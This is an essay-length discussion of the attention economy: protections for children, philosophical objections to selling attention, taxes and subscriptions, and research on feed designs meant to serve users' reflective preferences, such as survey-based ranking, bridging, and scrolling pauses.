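Nearly every part of the case against the companies is stronger when the user is a child. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that children are more susceptible to addiction and are not yet full moral agents. Shops may not sell cigarettes to a ten-year-old, but little stops the same child from going online, and children who stay offline miss a lot when schoolwork and friendships depend on the internet.

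A child's consent counts for less than an adult's. Parents can consent on a child's behalf, but they rarely see the feed and are not present each time the child decides to keep watching. Limiting a child's use is also less insulting than limiting an adult's, because adults are supposed to make some decisions for children. A company cannot easily justify keeping a nine-year-old's feed running by saying that it respects the child's choices.

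The trap may also be harder for children to escape. Bursztyn and colleagues studied only adults, but they suspect that children fear missing out more than adults do. *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design* (2026) reports that 28% of teenagers with public accounts had worries about privacy that made their lives worse. They found it hard to act on these worries because their friends expected them to conform. Teenagers are often mistaken about what their friends approve of, so some may be following a norm that few of them like.

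A young child is still developing the capacity that Aylsworth and Castro want people to protect, so most of the Kantian duty to protect it falls to parents, schools and the companies themselves. By sixteen, many teenagers can plan their own evenings and have good reasons for wanting to be online, such as finding people who share an interest or an illness. They can reasonably ask for a say in any limits, but a company that knows their age has less excuse than it has with Nora.

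## Should attention be bought and sold?

Omar spends forty minutes a day on a video app, about as long as he intends to. He likes the videos and knows that adverts pay for them, so the arguments about compulsion and exploitation barely apply to him. But the company still sells some of his attention to advertisers, and some philosophers and lawyers object to that sale, or at least to its terms.

### What do advertisers buy?

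No one can direct another person's mind, so the common claim that platforms sell attention can't be quite right. When Omar looks at an advert for running shoes, the shoe company does not get a supply of attention that it can store or resell.

Perhaps the platform sells access to Omar's attention by renting out a space in his feed. This describes the contract well enough, since the shoe company may pay for the space even if he scrolls past it. But advertisers would pay nothing for a space that nobody was likely to look at, so they must want more than the space.

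*The attention market* (2026), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that the market trades in the ability to influence people's attention, and loosely compares this with the labour market. An employer does not own a worker's hands but has a say in what they do during working hours. Similarly, a platform has some power over what Omar looks at next, and the shoe company pays it to use that power on the company's behalf.

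On this account, ranking and advertising are parts of the same business, because anything that makes the platform better at attracting Omar's attention gives it more to sell. The account would also explain why many online adverts get poor results, since the advertiser pays for a chance to influence Omar, and most such chances come to nothing.

Unlike a worker, who deals with the employer and collects the wages, Omar has no part in the platform's deal with the shoe company, does not know what the company paid and cannot turn it away. Still, most people think the right response to bad jobs is to limit working hours and make workplaces safer, not to abolish paid work. If the attention market is like the labour market, it may need rules rather than a ban.

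### What users gain

Defenders of the attention trade can point out that it gives billions of people free search, maps, video and a way to reach their friends. A teenager in Lagos can watch the same physics lectures as a banker in London. If the platforms charged a fee, the teenager might not be able to afford an amount the banker would hardly notice.

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), the economists Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers tried to measure how much people benefit from online services. They asked Americans to choose between keeping a type of service and giving it up for a year in return for a sum of money. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines, $8,400 to give up email and $320 to give up social media. For *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (2023), Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed nearly 40,000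 people in 13 countries about ten popular digital services. They estimated the total benefit to users at over $2.5 trillion a year, about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. Poorer people and poorer countries gained more relative to their incomes.

Freedom is also an argument for letting people sell their attention. Adults may give an evening to a church, a charity or a bad film without having to justify it. It would be strange if they could give their attention away but not exchange it for something they wanted.

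Critics can accept all these figures and still object to the trade. The studies compare having a service with not having it, but the critics question whether selling attention is a good way to pay for it. Omar would value the videos just as much if a subscription paid for them. The figures also support search much more strongly than feeds, since the median person valued search engines over fifty times as highly as social media. And the amount people demand to leave a social network while others stay may overstate what it adds to their lives, because of the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe.

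The defenders have some evidence that adverts do little damage. For years Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of adverts. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta, compared how much these people and ordinary users would need to be paid to leave Facebook. They found no significant difference among more than 53,000 participants, and could rule out a typical cost to users of more than about $3 a month. The study measured the effect of the adverts but not of the feed, which works in much the same way for both groups.

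### Four tests for a noxious market

The philosopher Debra Satz calls a market noxious if it is toxic to important human values. Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, apply her four tests to the attention economy. People usually defend markets by saying that they leave everyone better off and that people enter them freely, and the tests look for markets where one of these claims is false. Two tests concern harm to individuals and to society. The other two concern trading by people who are poor judges of the deal or too needy to refuse it. A bad enough result on one test can make a market noxious, and Castro and Pham think the attention economy does badly on all four.

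**Harm to individuals.** The test requires extreme harm, which pushes people below the minimum level of well-being a society should tolerate. Castro and Pham rely mainly on a 2017 book by the psychologist Jean Twenge. She found that teenagers who spent three or more hours a day on electronic devices were 35% more likely to have a risk factor for suicide. If 20 in 100 lighter users had a risk factor, 27 in 100 heavier users would. Twenge also found that loneliness and depression among teenagers began to rise around 2011, as smartphones spread.

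Castro and Pham add three studies to show that the media cause the unhappiness and not the reverse. Only one randomly assigned people to give something up, and in it people who left Facebook for a week were 55% less likely to feel stressed. The average improvements in the much larger deactivation experiments since then are too small to suggest extreme harm. Castro and Pham also accept that social media may make older adults less lonely.

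Twenge's figures are also hard to use against this market in particular, because the six hours a day she reports for high school seniors include two and a half hours of texting and an hour and a half of gaming. Much of that time is not for sale to advertisers. The attention economy may still fail the test for a minority, such as the children Rincón and her colleagues see in their clinic, but the evidence does not show that it fails for users in general.

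**Harm to society.** Satz is concerned here with markets that damage the institutions a democracy needs. A market in votes would be wrong even if every buyer and seller was happy with the trade. Castro and Pham argue that online media push people into like-minded groups, where they become more extreme. They cite the gunman who murdered some fifty people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and had been a regular on the website 8chan. They also cite an experiment in which groups of liberals and groups of conservatives held more extreme views after discussing politics among themselves.

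Neither example involves an engagement-optimised feed. 8chan was a message board, and the discussion groups would presumably have had the same effect in a village hall. Experiments on feeds themselves have had more mixed results. In some, ranking increased moral outrage or shifted opinions, but in another, removing it did not detectably change people's attitudes.

Castro and Pham's comparison with talk radio supports their case better. American political talk shows flourished after 1987, when broadcasters no longer had to follow the "fairness doctrine" on balanced coverage. The shows were partisan and reacted to the news more than they reported it. They had no recommender systems, but they depended on advertising, which rewards whatever keeps a loyal audience listening. If the comparison holds, some of the damage comes from selling attention, and changing the algorithm would not remove it.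 Castro and Pham think online media are worse because a listener can switch off a radio, whereas a phone keeps sending notifications and many people need it for work.

**Weak agency.** A market is suspect when it relies on choices by people who are not competent to make them, such as young children or addicts. Castro and Pham quote Sean Parker, an early president of Facebook, who said the company was "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology". They also describe the method in *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's guide for app designers. A notification brings users in, they do something simple such as opening a message, they get an unpredictable reward, and they then add a photo or a contact that gives them a reason to return.

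Parker's remark is evidence of what the designers intended, and Eyal had a method to sell, so neither proves that the techniques work. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with time limits is better evidence, and it suggests that self-control problems are substantial on average but vary widely from person to person. The market therefore does moderately badly on this test for adults as a whole, and very badly for children and for the minority of adults who overuse the apps most.

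**Vulnerability.** People with urgent needs cannot bargain properly. Sweatshop workers may fully understand their contracts but sign because their families need to eat. Castro and Pham argue that social media has become nearly as hard to refuse as sweatshop work. By 2015, 97% of American 12th-graders used social media, and in parts of Asia businesses prefer messaging apps to email.

The comparison with sweatshops is strained for most users, because missing a party is not like going hungry. It fits better for a shopkeeper whose customers all order through one app, but even the shopkeeper needs only the messages, and the company supplies the feed along with them. Castro and Pham say their concern would not apply if users could opt out of the features designed to hook them. This test therefore counts more against bundling the feed with the messages than against selling attention.

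Taken one at a time, the tests make a strong case about children and a weaker one about adults like Omar. Alcohol is similar. Selling it to most adults is fairly ordinary, but selling it to a twelve-year-old is dangerous, so countries restrict the trade without ending it. Castro and Pham also stop short of a ban, proposing limits on children's access, warnings modelled on those on cigarettes, and perhaps an industry board to rate apps, as another already does for video games.

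### Is attention the wrong kind of thing to sell?

Campbell (2025), in *The Commodification of Attention*, accepts that the market in attention is noxious but thinks this criticism leaves out a more basic wrong. If selling kidneys is wrong, a label advising people to keep both kidneys does not make the sale acceptable, and Campbell thinks the same is true of selling attention.

The argument borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who opposed commercial surrogacy partly because it treats children as commodities. For Anderson, something is a proper commodity only if market norms are the right ones to govern how people produce, exchange and enjoy it. Campbell argues that one market norm, competition, should not govern attention:

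1. Attention is scarce, so companies compete for it.
2. People get used to any given way of catching their eye, so the companies have to keep finding new ways and new places.
3. The competition therefore spreads into parts of life that ought not to be commercial, such as school, church, friendship and sleep.

Campbell's main example is the Twin Rivers school district in California, which needed money and sold companies the chance to advertise to its pupils. In other districts, report cards carried the McDonald's logo. Campbell also quotes Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix, who said of his company, "We're competing with sleep, on the margin."

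Most people would probably share Campbell's dislike of the report cards. But Campbell's argument depends on what competition leads to, so it is less separate from the argument about harm than Campbell suggests. Campbell accepts competition between restaurants because it improves the service. If a law kept advertisers out of schools and notifications out of bedrooms, it is unclear what would remain of Campbell's objection to selling Omar's attention at eight in the evening.

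People also sell their attention in ways nobody minds. Parents pay a babysitter largely to watch the children, and a therapist who stopped listening would be cheating the patient. Campbell could answer that the babysitter makes her own bargain and knows what she is watching and why, whereas the platform sells Omar's attention to a stranger. This is a good answer, but it shifts the objection from selling attention to reselling other people's.

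When Hastings said in 2017 that Netflix was competing with sleep, the company carried no adverts and made its money from subscriptions. It presumably competed for viewing time because people who watch a lot are less likely to cancel. Campbell wants governments to force platforms to adopt a different business model, and suggests monthly fees as one replacement, but judging by Netflix, fees would not end the competition for people's time.

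Campbell calls this remedy "coercive paternalism" and thinks users would lose little, since they get at best some fun from the present system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figures suggest they get a good deal more than that, though Campbell would reply that the apps could continue if they were financed differently. Much then depends on how many people could afford them.

### The law's part in the market

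Newman argues in *Attention Capitalism* (2026) that American law did much to build the attention economy, which defenders sometimes describe as the natural result of technology and consumer demand.

Tax law favours the trade in attention in some ways. Companies can deduct the whole cost of advertising in the year they pay for it, even though a successful campaign may build up a brand for years. Meta and Google collect no sales tax on most of the attention they sell, though an office generally pays sales tax when it buys a printer. Workers pay income tax on their wages, but users pay none on the services they receive in return for their attention.

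Courts have also treated "free" services leniently. Some have enforced YouTube's one-sided terms against video creators, reasoning that Google was providing a free service. In 2001 a group of internet users argued that they had lost something of value when the advertising firm DoubleClick used their data to target adverts at them. The court disagreed on the grounds that television viewers do not usually think adverts unjustly take the value of their attention. Newman replies that a targeted advert can be harder to ignore than one broadcast to everybody.

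Newman's account of radio describes the equivalent of a price rise in a service that is free to listeners. Until 1996, no American company could own more than forty stations. Congress then lifted the limit, and by 2002 one company owned over 1,200. Government lawyers reviewed many of the mergers but considered only harm to advertisers, not to listeners. With fewer rivals, station owners played more adverts and less music, so listeners had to give more attention for each song.

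These examples are good evidence that governments can change the terms of the trade. They do not show that the terms are unjust, since law also shapes ordinary markets such as the one for bread, or that the trade depends on favourable laws. The *New York Sun* was selling its readers' attention in 1833, long before the United States had antitrust laws or a permanent income tax. Newman's evidence better explains the market's size and concentration than its existence.

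Newman wants stricter antitrust enforcement but does not expect competition to solve the problem, since companies that compete for attention have a strong incentive to take more of it. This seems slightly at odds with the radio example, in which too little competition did the damage. Both could be true, because competition can reduce the adverts on each radio station and still leave a person with fifty apps on their phone facing fifty companies that are trying to interrupt them.

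Newman therefore also proposes hard limits on advertising. Certain British television channels are allowed no more than seven minutes of adverts an hour, or 11.67% of the time, and a law could limit adverts to the same share of a phone's screen. The cap would not make the feed shorter or less compelling, but it would make each extra minute of scrolling less profitable, unless advertisers bid up the price of the remaining space.

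### What Meta earns from an hour

Meta's revenue was $201 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and about 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps on a typical day. That is about $57 a year per person, or 16 cents a day. Estimates of how long people spend on the apps vary, so the table shows Meta's revenue per hour of use under different assumptions.

| Average time per person per day | Revenue per hour |
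|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 31 cents |
| 1 hour | 16 cents |
| 2 hours | 8 cents |

These are averages over very different people. Advertisers pay far more to reach someone in New York than someone in Dhaka. People also spend most of the hour looking at posts rather than adverts. Assuming an hour's use a day, if adverts took up a tenth of that time, Meta would be charging about $1.60 for each hour people spent looking at them.

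The 16 cents is one company's revenue, not its profit, from an hour of use, and it doesn't measure what that hour is worth to the user. The Americans in Allcott and colleagues' experiment could have earned $2.50 for every hour they gave up, but they still spent 61% of their usual time on the apps. Newman cites an estimate that tries to value people's time, which puts the attention American adults gave to such media in 2016 at nearly a third of the country's GDP, or roughly $8 an hour.

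A low price therefore proves neither that Meta cheats its users, who may be getting far more from the hour than Meta does, nor that the trade is harmless. If Nora loses an hour's sleep, Meta earns perhaps 16 cents from it, and the price does not reflect how tired she is the next day.

### A right to attention

If attention belongs to people in the way their bodies do, taking it without permission would violate their rights. Campbell describes several arguments for a right to attention. Bartlomiej Chomanski derives it from a right to mental integrity, which protects the mind from interference as other rights protect the body. Anuj Puri bases it on autonomy, and Jasper Tran treats attention as property. In *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, Fortney (2025) draws on Buddhist texts to argue that the right covers more than the freedom to direct one's attention as one likes.

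Campbell also argues that consent requires attention. People have to attend to a proposal before they can agree to it, and they need time to think about how they want to live. A company that fills all that time undermines their ability to consent to anything, including its own service. This may be true of a few people, but most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment found the time to set limits on their apps when the researchers offered them a way to.

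Any such right has to allow for the distractions people constantly cause one another in ordinary life. Campbell proposes that a distraction violates the right only if it uses a "supernormal stimulus", an exaggerated version of something humans evolved to notice. Very fatty, sugary food is an example, and an endless feed of new things may be another. The line is hard to draw, because this test would probably count Facebook's red notification badges as violations but might also count fire engines.

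Newman opposes making attention rights the basis of reform. Nearly everyone who speaks wants somebody to listen, so a right to attention would conflict with the right to free speech, which American courts protect strongly. Newman also worries that talk of individual rights would crowd out the question of what kind of attention market a society wants.

One problem with a property right is that owners can sell what they own. Platforms would only need to add a sentence to their terms of service, and users would give up the right without reading the terms. Lawmakers could make the right impossible to give up, as they do with the right to vote, but then Omar could not trade his attention for videos even if he wanted to. Narrower rights seem more promising. A right to use a messaging service without its feed would deal with the bundling that troubles Castro and Pham, and Omar could still trade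 his attention for videos.

### A tax on attention capture

A factory that pollutes a river makes its neighbours bear part of the cost of its goods. Economists often recommend a tax equal to that cost, known as a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, so that the factory has a reason to pollute less. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, propose one for platforms. They regard attention as a commons, like a fishery, which companies will overuse if each thinks only of its own catch. The ideal tax on each unit of attention would be:

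tax = cost to society − cost to the platform

with both costs measured at the level of use that would be best for society.

Nobody knows the cost to society, so Belgroun and colleagues discuss substitutes. One, proposed by Carnovale and Ramirez, is to tax a platform only for the time each user spends beyond a threshold, at a rate based on what the platform earns from extra time. Suppose the threshold is one hour a day and the platform earns 16 cents an hour. The platform pays no tax on Omar's forty minutes. If Nora watches for two and a half hours, the platform earns 40 cents and pays 24 cents in tax, leaving the 16 cents it would have kept if she had stopped after an hour. It would then have no direct reason to keep her watching past an hour, and might stop sending her notifications as she neared the threshold. Belgroun and colleagues also suggest a similar charge for notifications above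 a certain number.

An ordinary tax on advertising revenue does much less to change this incentive. Maryland taxes digital advertising at rates that rise to 10% for companies with over $15 billion in worldwide revenue. Such a company still keeps 90% of what it earns from each extra minute. Newman suggests that rates should probably be well above ordinary sales taxes, and notes that taxes make up about 37% of the price of American cigarettes. Even at that rate, a longer session would still be profitable. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson support a tax on digital advertising because it could push companies towards subscriptions.

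The threshold tax also has weaknesses, because time is a poor measure of harm. Someone who follows a three-hour course on YouTube would cost the platform more in tax than a girl who spends fifty minutes on videos that make her hate her body. Belgroun and colleagues recognise this and suggest limiting the tax to very large platforms, or to those with signs of heavy use, such as long hours among their most active fifth of users.

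They say less about who bears the harm. Pigouvian taxes are for harm to outsiders, such as the people downstream. Political polarisation harms outsiders, but Nora's lost sleep mostly harms Nora, who is a party to the deal. Economists can still justify a tax when people harm themselves through lapses of self-control, but the right rate would then depend on how much of their use they regret rather than on their total use. Omar's rate could be zero however many hours he spends on the feed.

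It is also unclear who would end up paying the tax. Advertisers might bear much of it and pass it on to their customers, depending on how easily they can advertise elsewhere.

### Paying to avoid adverts

The simplest way to stop selling people's attention is to let them pay for the service instead. Meta began selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union in 2023 and in Britain in 2025. The British price started at £2.99 a month on the web, or about £36 a year, which is not far from the $57 a year that Meta earns from its average user.

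Extending this to everyone would be harder than the average suggests, because some people would refuse to pay, and Meta could keep them only by showing them adverts or charging others more. If a tenth of its users paid and the rest used the apps free and without adverts, each subscriber would have to pay about $574 a year to replace Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta could survive on less, but the figure shows how heavily the free apps depend on advertising. Campbell suggests that a premium version could subsidise an inferior free one, which might be possible for a smaller and cheaper service.

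If the free version keeps its adverts, only people who can afford a subscription can protect their attention. Belgroun and colleagues cite the writer Matthew Crawford, who has described silence as a luxury good. Subscribers would tend to be the people advertisers most want to reach, so the company might also show everyone else more adverts to make up for the lost advertising revenue.

Perhaps few people would subscribe in any case. The experiment with Facebook's advert-free users suggests that adverts only slightly reduce the value people get from the service, so most would have little reason to pay to remove them.

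A subscription also removes only the adverts. Nora could pay her £2.99 and still see the same videos at midnight, in the same order, with the next one starting automatically. The company would earn nothing directly from her extra hour, which is an improvement. But it would still want her to renew, and it would probably keep treating her viewing as a sign that she was satisfied unless it asked her in the morning whether she was glad she had stayed up.

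## Can a feed be designed to serve users' considered judgement?

A company could ask Nora, the next time she opened the app, whether she was glad she had stayed up. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that some platforms have tried this. Most of the questions companies ask, though, are about single posts. Designers can also bring a feed closer to what people want on reflection by moving certain kinds of post up or down, giving users more control, or slowing the scrolling.

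### Ranking by answers

To rank by survey answers, a company asks a small random sample of viewers a question and trains a model on their answers. The model predicts how every user would answer about every video, and the ranking score combines this prediction with likes and replies. Because the company chooses whom to ask, a few very active users cannot dominate the answers as they can the clicks. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect, so the predictions can be badly wrong about any one person.

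Facebook asks some viewers of its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" According to the answers, 48% of the videos that the company's older rules had picked as matches for viewers' interests were real matches. A model trained on the answers raised that share to 63%. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that adding the model to the ranking, in a test on over 10 million users, produced 5.4% more high ratings, 6.8% fewer low ones and 5.2% more engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a week-long test on another short-video platform in which satisfaction and watch time also both rose.

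These are real improvements in what people see. But Nora might truthfully answer that the crying stranger matches her interests "a great deal", which would make the model even more likely to show her someone similar at midnight.

Much depends on what users are asked. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a survey in which Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the app for more posts like the one they had just seen. Ranking by the predicted answers cut "not interested" reports by 2.6% over two weeks and raised sessions per user by 0.03%. People saw fewer unwelcome videos, but they were asked to predict whether they would return, which is the company's goal. Someone who wishes they could stay away from an app may still expect to return to it. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any longer-term value to users.

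Asking users about a whole session would come closer to Nora's problem. But the workshop participants agreed that most ranking changes affect people's overall satisfaction too little to measure reliably, which makes it hard to use satisfaction to guide ranking. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being.

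### Quality signals and long tests

Companies also score posts for quality, regardless of who sees them. The score may come from paid raters, from software that recognises clickbait, or from the record of the website a post links to. Giving weight to quality usually reduces engagement at first, because many platforms have found that their most engaging posts tend to be of lower quality.

The loss does not always last. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a test's early result wrongly indicated the direction of the long-term effect.

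| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality signals from the ranking | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube lowers the rank of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than without the change after three months |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

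Such reversals are rare. At Netflix, results at two weeks and two months led to the same decision in 95% of experiments. But the specialists at the workshop behind this paper thought reversals were more common in a few areas, including changes to content quality. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less, and a manager who judged YouTube's change after three weeks would have cancelled it.

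Companies have reason to wait for the later result because they care most about retention, or whether people keep coming back. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by engagement* that a platform's leaders would generally give up a substantial amount of engagement for better retention. Retention is also a somewhat better guide to considered preferences than viewing time, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But it is an imperfect guide, because a student who opens Instagram every day for fear of missing out also counts as retained.

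### How a better goal can be gamed

Suppose a platform ranks videos by how likely viewers are to say a video was worth their time. A physiotherapist posts exercises for back pain, and 60% of viewers say yes. Someone else posts a useless stretch and tells viewers it has helped their back, and 70% say yes. The useless video ranks higher, and other creators start copying its claim.

If the platform asked again a week later, perhaps 50% would still say yes to the exercises and only 10% to the stretch. But fewer people would reply, and new videos would go unrated for a week. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for raising it.

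People also game the controls. Cunningham and colleagues describe users who report or block posts to push them down in other people's feeds. Some platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count, or by giving less weight to signals from users they do not trust.

### Reranking by content

Engagement ranking tends to reward a post that one political side loves, even if the other side hates it. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans like a post mocking a Republican senator, while 50% of each party like a post explaining a new tax credit. In an evenly divided audience, the mocking post has the higher average approval, 55% to 50%. If the ranking instead uses the lower of the two parties' approval rates, the tax post wins by 50% to 20%.

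Twitter built its fact-checking notes on this idea, and an internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments which appealed across political lines tended to be of much higher quality. But a small minority's complaint may be true and important without ever winning over the majority, and the method would then rank it below something trivial that most people like, such as a picture of a puppy.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested bridging against other ways of reordering feeds. Stray and colleagues found small changes in use and experience, and hostility between the political parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five alternative feeds. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States.

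Promoting bridging posts did not by itself produce a statistically significant reduction in hostility. A version that also pushed down insults and outrage did (0.042), and so did adding posts from reliable news organisations (0.044). The two bridging results were too close together to show that pushing down outrage made the difference. None of these changes measurably improved people's well-being or, more surprisingly, their knowledge of the news. Adding news reduced hostility the most, but it also made people's reported experience slightly worse.

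The experiment covered only desktop computers, but people mostly use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed its feed on every device might have a larger effect. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the browser extension completed the last survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that the dropouts had biased the results.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a shorter experiment on hostile posts, with 1,256 American X users recruited before the 2024 election. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. For some participants, the extension moved posts with at least four signs far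 down the feed. Others saw more of these posts than usual, and control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error were wide, and the true warming could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. They did not spend significantly less time on X or like and repost significantly less, though the study was too small to rule out modest drops.

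Both experiments show that reordering posts can change attitudes a little. They provide less evidence that people would choose the new order. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from the tweets people said they wanted was also less angry and hostile than Twitter's own, but it may have reinforced people's existing views, which bridging is meant to avoid.

### Buttons that say no

The simplest control is a button marked "not interested". Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's version with automated accounts. To simulate an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, they had each account watch every video on the topic until it made up around 40% of the feed. They then copied each account's history into several new accounts so that they could treat identical accounts differently.

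| What the account did next | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "not interested" | 4.75% |

So the button works, at least for an account that presses it every time. But TikTok hides it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, and its effect can wear off. Kaplan and colleagues had some of the accounts start watching their old topic again. In 11 of 15 runs, accounts that had previously only skipped these videos soon saw significantly more of them than accounts that kept skipping. The same happened in 5 of 15 runs with accounts that had used the button.

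Most people would probably want a feed to adjust when they start watching different cooking videos, since tastes change. The same approach is worse for someone who is trying to give up betting and watches one betting video in a weak moment, because the system treats the lapse as a change of mind. A button that said "never show me this, even if I watch it" would serve that person better.

Real users press buttons less consistently than automated accounts, and TikTok may have changed its system since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes.

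Few people use such controls. In a survey for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), only 56% of American YouTube users knew that the site had a "not interested" button, although most of those who knew about it had tried it. Cunningham and colleagues write that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of people use any ranking control beyond following accounts. They also cite an internal Meta document showing that 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Offering a setting and changing the default can therefore have very different effects, even when users have the same options.

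### Feeds from outside the company

Users could also have someone other than the platform rank their posts. Bluesky, which had about 40 million users in October 2025, lets people choose feeds made by outsiders inside its app. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) calls this the first widely used example of "middleware", meaning outside software that ranks a platform's posts for its users. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which gives scientists personalised recommendations of posts about academic papers. Other tools let people build feeds without writing code, and some of these feeds have tens of thousands of users.

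A scientist who chooses a feed of new papers has made a considered choice about what to see. This choice also puts pressure on the feed's creator, because users can leave the feed with one tap without leaving their friends. But somebody has to maintain the feed and pay for the computers, and if the creator turns to advertising, the incentive to maximise engagement returns. Middleware also needs a platform that allows it, and Bluesky, which does, has far fewer users than Facebook.

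### Asking for a feed in plain words

Language models let users describe the feed they want instead of programming it, but people often do not know what to ask for. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered whether they want sarcasm, or jokes that mock people they like.

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe an ideal Bluesky feed. A language model then interviewed half of them about what the feed was for and which borderline posts belonged in it. The rest received similar advice in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the feed based on their first description, and 23% had no preference. Those who worked alone were split almost evenly between their two feeds.

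People therefore seem to benefit from thinking harder about what they want, though nearly a third did not like the result. The study compared posts and did not track use over weeks, so it cannot show whether anyone would keep using such a feed. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that many people will write full sentences to an assistant when so few will press a button.

In Popowski and colleagues' system, the language model also determines which posts fit the description, and users may find the results hard to check. *PILOT* (2025) describes a more cautious design, in which the model turns a request into proposed rules, adds them only after the user accepts them, and never ranks the posts itself. Nora could ask such a system to exclude videos about illness or divorce and see exactly which rule was keeping them out.

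### Pauses and stopping points

A better selection of videos may still keep Nora up, so some designers try to interrupt the scrolling. The app one sec makes people wait briefly when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, then asks whether they want to continue. In a six-week study of 280 users, people turned back about a third of the time. TIME reports that app openings fell by 57% in total, because people also tried to open the apps less often. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app* also reports that users became more satisfied with how they used their phones. But these people had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, so a pause that a platform imposed on everyone would probably do less. The app's developers also collaborated on the research.

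Breaks during a session are harder to design well. In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) studied 104 people for a week on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. After 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, their phones interrupted them in one of three ways, chosen at random: a pop-up suggesting a break, a picture that gradually became harder to see, or vibration that grew stronger. The pop-up stopped people fastest, but if they did not act on it at once, they soon rated it much worse, while their ratings of the fading picture fell less. The type of interruption made little difference to people with low impulsivity, but the most impulsive did best with the pop-up. Every long session triggered an interruption, so the study shows which type worked best but not how many people would have stopped anyway.

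Tiredness may matter as well. In *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025), an earlier study with a similar pop-up, sleepy people were more willing to accept the reminder but less likely to act on it. This fits Nora at midnight fairly well and is another reason to let her set limits earlier in the day.

Designers can also remove infinite scroll. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) tested a mock social network in which people had to choose one of four reactions to each post before they could see the next. Participants reported paying more attention to the posts but found having to react constantly frustrating. On a real platform, this design would also give the company a reaction to every post, which it could use to predict engagement. An ordinary "next page" button would restore the stopping point without collecting so much data.

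People dismiss friction or turn it off if it annoys them. Meinhardt and colleagues explain this by reactance, the resentment people feel when something restricts their freedom. Some of the annoyance is intended, though, because people have to notice a pause for it to stop them.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their agreement. A company is being paternalistic if it decides that sad videos are bad for Nora and quietly removes them from her feed, even if she sleeps better as a result. It is not being paternalistic if its app pauses at eleven because she asked it to.

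No feed is neutral, so one that aims at Nora's well-being steers her no more than one that aims at her viewing time. But a designer who aims at her well-being also claims to know what is good for her, and may be wrong. Perhaps the videos help her grieve. The company has a much better claim to know if it relies on what she says in the morning, and if she can easily overrule the company.

Many people keep the company's default settings, so an off switch alone does not solve the problem. A company could reduce this by asking new users a few questions about how they want to spend their time and basing their defaults on the answers.

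Reducing political hostility needs a different defence. It is mainly meant to protect other people and democratic politics, so it is not really paternalism, and a user's wish for more insults does not settle the matter. But somebody still has to decide which posts are hostile. Piccardi and colleagues took their eight signs of hostility from earlier academic research, and expert judges chose three of the five feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. About three-quarters of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform could make the same change for millions of people who had not, and hardly anyone would notice if the platform favoured one party.

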